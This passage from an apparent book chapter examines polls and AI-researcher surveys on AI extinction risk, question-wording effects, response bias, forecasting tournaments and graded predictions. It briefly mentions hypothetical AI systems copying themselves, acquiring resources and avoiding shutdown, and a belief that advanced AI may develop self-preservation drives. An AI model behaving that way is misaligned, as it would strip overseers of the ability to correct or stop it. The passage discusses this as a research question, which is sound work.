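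Most later polls asked about the speed of AI development. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 and asked whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-four per cent said too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

That majority was already there, so it can't be credited to Coxon and Amodei. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 per cent in a survey on 17–23 February. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did, so its figure would probably have been higher without that option. YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May. These polls used different wordings and panels, so a small change is possible, but they show no surge of support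 for slowing down after the most publicised week in the history of the debate.

The gap between the parties may have widened. In YouGov's poll of late May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll, taken after Trump had called the danger a hoax, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Some Republicans may have followed Trump's lead, but a comparison between two pollsters is weak evidence of that. The parties still agreed on human control. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. But 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39 per cent trusted neither party with it.

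Ten days after Coxon's resignation, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The question about AI acting on its own comes closer to the specialists' worry than any question about speed, but "harm people" could mean anything from a self-driving lorry running somebody over to human extinction.

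The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, shows how much the wording matters. Respondents had to choose between two policies for the most advanced systems. One was a temporary ban until research proved more powerful systems safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
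| Compulsory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Sanders could cite the last row, while his opponents could cite the one above it. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. That position is close to the ban, which only 21 per cent preferred to standards. The respondents came from online panels that people join by choice, and the institute has an interest in the result, but it published the wording of its questions and tested several versions.

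### Wanting AI slower is not the same as fearing extinction

People can want slower AI for reasons unrelated to losing control of it, such as fear of job losses. In May 2026, 65 per cent of the 2,064 adults polled by CBS News (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) had found the same view among seven in ten adults in March, with the youngest the most pessimistic. AP-NORC's respondents were about as likely to give high priority to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control.

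Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, gave both reasons in an interview quoted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). His first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, because people relate to it. A pollster who asked him only about the speed of AI development couldn't tell which reason led to his answer.

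Data centres add a third reason, since they use a lot of electricity and land and people can see them from the road. They had become an issue in several races for the November midterm elections. In the June survey, 57 per cent preferred a ban on local data centres to having them without any AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections. So some of the hostility to local data centres was about AI itself. Pollsters probably also record some objections to the buildings as concern about AI.

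Differences by age are another reason not to read one attitude into all these answers. The June survey found that 73 per cent of voters over 64 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41 per cent of those under 35. In September AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Opinion may have changed over the summer, but it is at least as likely that the two surveys' questions brought different worries to mind. A young person looking for a first job, for example, has an obvious reason to want AI to slow down.

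Conversely, someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone may still oppose an American slowdown because they believe a less careful country would build it first.

### Can a single evening change people's minds?

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

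They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, but the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose by only 6 points, from about 51 to 57 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

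Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them, but these numbers are too small to mean much. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, so some people who were impressed by it may have rated their earlier knowledge lower as a result.

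The audience was also alarmed before Soares spoke. Kestin and Soares asked about the 2023 extinction statement, and 93 per cent agreed with it before the talk, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in 2023 and about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title do not represent Harvard or the country, and only 4 of the 89 were undergraduates. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and those who disliked the talk may have been quicker to leave. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and also that people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, which had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

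The result still plausibly supports the modest conclusion that a short, well-presented case for alarm moves some people who are new to it. The case for calm can also move people. When the Munk debate audience heard both sides at equal length in 2023, its vote moved a few points towards LeCun and Mitchell.

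## What do AI researchers believe, and how far can surveys show it?

Before Soares spoke at Harvard, the median member of his audience put the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50 per cent. Kestin and Soares had adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5 per cent. Most researchers who answer such surveys consider a catastrophe on that scale unlikely but possible, and very few mention it when asked what worries them most. The percentages are less reliable than they look, because rewording a question can change them a lot and most of the people invited never reply.

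### Asking for dates and probabilities

Bostrom and Müller's survey of 170 people in 2012 and 2013, which Etzioni distrusted, defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave such machines an even chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050 and a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after such machines arrived, and put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at about one in three.

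In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group where Katja Grace is lead researcher, surveyed much larger samples of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the two later surveys and compares them with the first. It defines high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Bostrom and Müller did, requiring machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", so its forecast dates are not comparable with theirs.

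| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every job better | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
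| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two rounds, and the expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. But the researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, and the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. So Hinton and Bengio were not typical of AI researchers, who seem to have treated the new models mainly as evidence about when advanced AI would arrive. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest.

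The forecast dates deserve little trust. A job consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every job better too. Yet the researchers asked about jobs put a 50% chance of this 69 years later than those asked about tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that the jobs group first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind.

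The form of the answer also affected the forecast. Some respondents gave the number of years until the probability of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50 per cent, and their combined forecast was 17 years. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a combined forecast of 34 years.

Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress might become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median probability that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession was only 10 per cent within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60 per cent within 30 years. Most researchers evidently take Good's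 mechanism seriously but think it would work more slowly than he expected.

### Four questions about extinction

Nearly all respondents to the 2023 survey answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For one, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Of all respondents, 58 per cent gave it at least 5 per cent, and 38 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent.

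Each respondent then received one of three versions of a more direct question, chosen at random. The basic version asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power, and 47 per cent of those who got it answered 10 per cent or higher. The share was 41 per cent for a version limited to the next 100 years, and 51 per cent for a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

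The last result is inconsistent as a set of probabilities. The median was 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for the basic version, but losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Respondents got one version or the other at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation. People often find an event more believable when its description includes a cause, because the cause gives them a story to imagine.

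The result also depends on which average is reported. Answers to the basic version of the question had a median of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. When respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, the mean for the extremely bad one was 9 per cent. A journalist could therefore cite the same survey to report that AI researchers put the risk at 5, 9, 10 or 16 per cent.

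Other surveys loosely fit this picture. In a 2019 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2 per cent to an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, 36 per cent agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72 per cent of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, though one person could consistently give all three answers.

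AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 it still described the results as "coming soon". A newer survey seems to show a shift in what researchers want. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 per cent of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 per cent said faster progress would.

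Part of that difference may be real, since a great deal happened in 2026. But the 2023 question was about AI progress worldwide and did not offer stopping as an answer, while only a few companies do frontier development. A university researcher could want those companies to slow down and still hope for faster progress elsewhere.

### Asking what worries people most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), which they believe is the largest such survey so far. They asked respondents to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI, and deliberately didn't ask for probabilities. About 3 per cent named an existential risk.

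In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how the team sorted 3,718 of these answers by hand. The most common category was deliberate use for harm, at 10.6 per cent, followed by inappropriate use (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and job losses (7.1 per cent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, less than hype about AI (5.1 per cent). The share for existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

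The 3 per cent figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0 per cent. It put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent), and one that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready" under "safety" (1.6 per cent). "Advanced AI", which included superintelligent systems, accounted for another 2.0 per cent. Together, the five categories cover at most 12 per cent, since one answer could count in several. A broader definition would therefore make the worry up to four times as common, but still a minority view.

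These results do not contradict AI Impacts' findings. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity, and is also certain that faked videos are misleading voters this year. If AI Impacts asks her how likely extinction is, she answers 10 per cent and joins the 47 per cent in its headline figure. If the London team asks for her greatest worry, she writes "misinformation" and joins the 97 per cent who did not mention existential risk. Both answers are honest, because the first question is about how likely extinction is and the second is about what worries her most.

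AI Impacts' own data suggest that many researchers are like her. In 2023, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, more than for any other scenario. The share was much lower for a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals. When Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument that a machine gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

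Karanam's conclusion that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat goes further than the London survey can support. Respondents could name only one worry, so their answers can't show that they were unconcerned about everything else. Only 4.5 per cent named bias, but that doesn't mean the rest don't care about discrimination.

However, the result is evidence against a strong reading of AI Impacts' numbers. Somebody who firmly believed in a one-in-ten chance of everybody dying would probably mention it first. So few did that many researchers' probabilities seem to be loosely held estimates. In the 2023 survey, only 10.3 per cent had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines more intelligent than people, so the well-known 5 per cent figure partly reflects the first guesses of people who had seldom considered the subject.

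### Who replies and who pays

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 85 per cent did not take part. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the results in pictures, and a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told *Scientific American* that he read the questions and declined because many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

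AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think this made little difference. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents could earn $50, which gave people with no interest in the topic a reason to take part. The questions about extinction did not drive many away, since 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end. Most important, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.

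This last check is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. It can't rule out that people who find the subject silly stayed away, because they would be missing from every group of respondents, including those who had hardly thought about it. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons. Twelve answered, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. Twelve answers are far too few to estimate how common that motive is.

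Response rates also differed measurably between groups. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply, and they expected machines to overtake people sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimates of danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

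About 1,570 researchers in the AI Impacts survey, roughly one in twelve of everyone contacted, gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. This refutes the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, but it can't prove that half the profession is, because the views of those who did not reply are unknown.

According to AI Impacts, the London survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent, did not clearly explain how invitees were chosen, and excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, but anyone who dismisses the 5 per cent median because of a 15 per cent response rate has even more reason to doubt the London survey's 3 per cent.

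The other common complaint is that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers think the funding influenced how the questions were framed. Grace replies that much of the money went to paying participants to raise the response rate, and that it would make little sense to spend $100,000 on reducing bias in order to please a funder with a biased result.

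Grace's reply is convincing about the answers but less so about the choice of questions, since a funder who cares about extinction will pay for surveys about it whatever the answers are. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Dietterich objected that respondents had to assume somebody would build high-level machine intelligence. He was right about the question with five outcomes, but the three direct questions about extinction did not contain that assumption, and the answers to them were at least as pessimistic.

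The London team also had a point of view. Karanam traces the language of existential risk to a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" and presents the results as a corrective to media hype. She is open about having used personal judgement to sort the answers. That judgement matters because the dispute is about whether 3 per cent or 12 per cent of researchers share a certain fear.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

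The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, found the most extreme effect of question format. It asked members of the public with college degrees how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was one in 15 million.

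The first answer is 750,000 times the second. In a population of eight billion, the first implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. A government would treat AI as an emergency if it believed the first figure, but would consider lightning a greater danger if it believed the second.

AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that all of its respondents who said 5 per cent meant something minute. Someone with a tiny probability in mind who wanted a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers wrote numbers above 10, and it would be strange if they all meant a fraction of 1 per cent. Those who had thought most about the subject, and so had more practice with unlikely events, gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. AI Impacts also knew of only one experiment that had found such a large effect.

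The lower estimate is not clearly the more accurate one. People shown a list of rare accidents may infer that the right answer is also rare, and people given a box for percentages may pick a convenient number between 0 and 100. Most members of the public probably had no estimate in mind and made one up from cues in the form. The effect may be smaller for researchers, who know more about AI and are more comfortable with numbers, but their answers about loss of control show that it affects them too.

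The Forecasting Research Institute also had trouble with the wording of a question for its regular panel of experts. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that each description had fitted best. The average expert predicted 23 per cent for rapid progress, and the institute first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. An expected share of votes is different from a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55 per cent of the vote may have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The institute corrected its report in December 2025 after readers pointed this out.

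The panel has a great advantage over a single survey because the institute can question the same people again. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from wave one, about a year later. If the same people give a new answer to the same question, the change can't come from a different sample or different wording.

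### What p(doom) measures

Some estimates of p(doom) differ because people use the same name for different quantities. Others differ because people disagree about the risk, as Roman Yampolskiy and LeCun clearly do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent with LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

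| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Loss of control over AI causes it | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes it within 100 years | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

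The people in the last row work on preventing such disasters and attended by invitation, so we would expect them to be worried. Their answers still ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, partly because they understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Moravec would presumably have thought it likely that humans would lose power, but unlikely that anything he would call doom would happen.

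AI Impacts admits that its own figures have this weakness. It included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, so nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, which suggests that extinction may be only a small part.

"Catastrophe" can mean much less than either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10 per cent. The examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. These estimates are alarming, but they are not evidence about human extinction, and a headline that put them beside the AI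 Impacts survey would be misleading.

A single number also doesn't show the assumptions behind it. Someone who wants strict laws may give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop the race in time. Someone else may give a low one because they think the machines will be harmless, and so may see no need for such laws. For the same reason, it is hard to learn much from Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade unless he also says what he assumes the companies will do.

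### Why experts disagree

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, to find out how the beliefs of people who worry about AI differ from those of people who don't. About 10 per cent replied, giving a sample of 111. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

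The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. On average, academics were close to neutral (2.93) on the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while the safety researchers disagreed strongly (1.29).

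So the dispute between Russell and LeCun over the coffee-fetching robot also divides less famous researchers. But the clusters only describe tendencies. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about the arguments for worry. Sixty-three per cent of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and only 21 per cent knew it fairly well or better. Field's summary mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all. He concludes that explaining the basic concepts would help communicate AI safety.

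That may be true, but the cause could also run the other way, since people who find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it than people who find it silly. The terms also come from one community's literature, so knowing them is partly a sign of belonging to it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field himself belonged. They were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine-learning concepts, so each group lacked some of the other's knowledge.

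After studying researchers' general attitudes, Field turned to a specific issue, the automation of AI research. In August and September 2025, he and his colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would progress from assistants to independent developers of AI, but disagreed about how soon this would happen and what would follow. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the company researchers. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for their own use, out of public view.

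Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, sums up the company researchers' position as worry about automating their own job above all others. Twenty-five chosen interviewees cannot represent a profession, but the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* a year later shared the concern. The difference between companies and universities has at least two explanations. Company staff see unreleased models and so may know more, but they also work among people who believe in rapid progress and own shares whose value depends on it.

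METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the source of such disagreements (METR 2025). In a pilot study, 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) estimated what would happen to society if certain results showed that AI was speeding up its own development. Unlike a single p(doom), answers to such questions can show whether people disagree about the technology or about its effects on the world.

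Experts still disagree widely, even on questions with a clear answer. In a 2025 survey of the institute's panel, one quarter gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent.

### What happened when the two sides talked

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried hardest to find out whether discussion reduces disagreement. In 2022 it held a tournament in which 88 superforecasters and 74 experts estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100 and exchanged their reasons. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, 3 per cent among AI specialists, 2 per cent among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 per cent among specialists in existential risk generally. The uncertainty range for the AI specialists' median was wide, from about 0.5 to 10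 per cent.

Superforecasters and AI specialists each have a reason to discount the other's forecasts. Superforecasters are good at predicting elections and wars months or a few years ahead, often by assuming that things will go on much as before. But nobody has a track record of predicting events at the end of the century. The specialists know the subject better, but many chose it because they were already worried.

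In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for a longer exchange. They read each other's arguments and looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. Neither side moved substantially towards the other. At the end the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

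One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would show, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. A few years of evidence could not settle the matter for people who disagreed about how the world generally works, and in particular how quickly it can change.

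When the institute asked about the next thousand years instead of the rest of the century, the gap nearly closed. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Most of these sceptics thought AI could do harm, but that people had much longer to deal with it.

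## Whose predictions have held up?

In 2023, worried and sceptical forecasters compared their views and found that hardly any evidence due before 2030 would bring them closer to agreement about extinction. Enough time has passed to check narrower predictions about how fast AI would improve, whether it would speed up its own development, and how it would behave when it had a chance to do damage. These need to be judged separately, because someone who correctly predicted the speed of progress may still be wrong about how AI behaves.

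### Dates for human-level AI

People who name a year for human-level AI have a poor record. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 such forecasts, made since the 1950s, from a database that the Singularity Institute had compiled. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong in the meantime. A similar share of the 15 forecasts that had already failed fell in the same range.

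Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that AI researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke seems unfair.

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's, rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. As a result, Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again. This time, 54 per cent of forecasts by AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27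 per cent of those by other AI researchers.

The corrected data still justify a lot of uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. But the common inference that it must be far off doesn't follow, because bad forecasters can predict dates that are too late as well as too early.

People worried about AI made some of the worst forecasts. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and Yudkowsky set 2010 as his target for a superhuman AI. Vinge's range of dates extends to 2030.

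Well-known figures have not done much better recently. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had judged five prominent predictions by August 2026, four of them as misses. Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei expected it to be writing 90 per cent of code by then, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The site covers the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. But all four men have also warned of catastrophe, and a habit of naming dates too early affects those warnings as much as their promises.

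### Forecasts since 2025

Forecasters can learn more from questions with a definite answer in a year or two. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who co-founded a charity that steers people towards careers in AI safety, scored 18 months of forecasts on such questions. He found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, expecting much less progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who took the leaders' promises of something in six months to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

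Todd includes his own mistakes, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd says he assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. He also says he failed to appreciate that going from 2 to 4 per cent on a test takes about as much improvement as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can rise much faster than one would expect.

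He chose which forecasts to score, and he had some reason to like the result, since in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reached a more mixed verdict on a different set of people. Its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter, who made predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. They were much more alarmed than AI researchers in general.

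| Question | Who answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on repairing real software, end of 2025 | The same | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on professional hacking contests, end of 2025 | The same | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | The same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
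| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | The same | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

The alarmed newsletter readers were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, while Todd and most of his panel guessed much too low, even though they answered months later and knew more. This counts in favour of the alarmed. But the readers greatly overestimated how worried about technology their fellow citizens would become.

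However, the readers who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, though the difference may be chance. People can agree on next year's AI test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level machines will arrive, so an accurate forecast for 2025 is only weak evidence that the same person's forecast for 2035 will be right.

Sceptics were right about the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society adopts inventions much more slowly than companies produce them. The growth in AI companies' revenue is harder for them to explain. According to Epoch AI, the leading companies' annualised revenue grew almost fivefold during 2025, so customers were evidently finding uses for AI faster than even its most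 enthusiastic followers expected.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala thought people could forecast progress quite well when it depended on "grind", meaning hard work and money, but hardly at all when it depended on insight. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They said its age suggested it would probably not be solved soon.

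On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's recollection that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

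The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a foundation offers $1 million for solving each of them. The AI researchers who thought in December 2024 that a machine would not solve a problem of that kind until about 2054 were wrong by 28 years. Todd also underestimated AI's progress, giving a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's advance in mathematics, which he did in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

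The proof also counts against some much older claims. Lovelace thought a machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do, but nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody could have told Claude which steps to take. Lighthill expected the number of possible steps to overwhelm any program that worked on a realistic problem. The proof is also evidence against Bender and colleagues' comparison with a parrot, if it means that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. They could still argue that Claude understands nothing, and Searle certainly would, because no proof could count against his argument.

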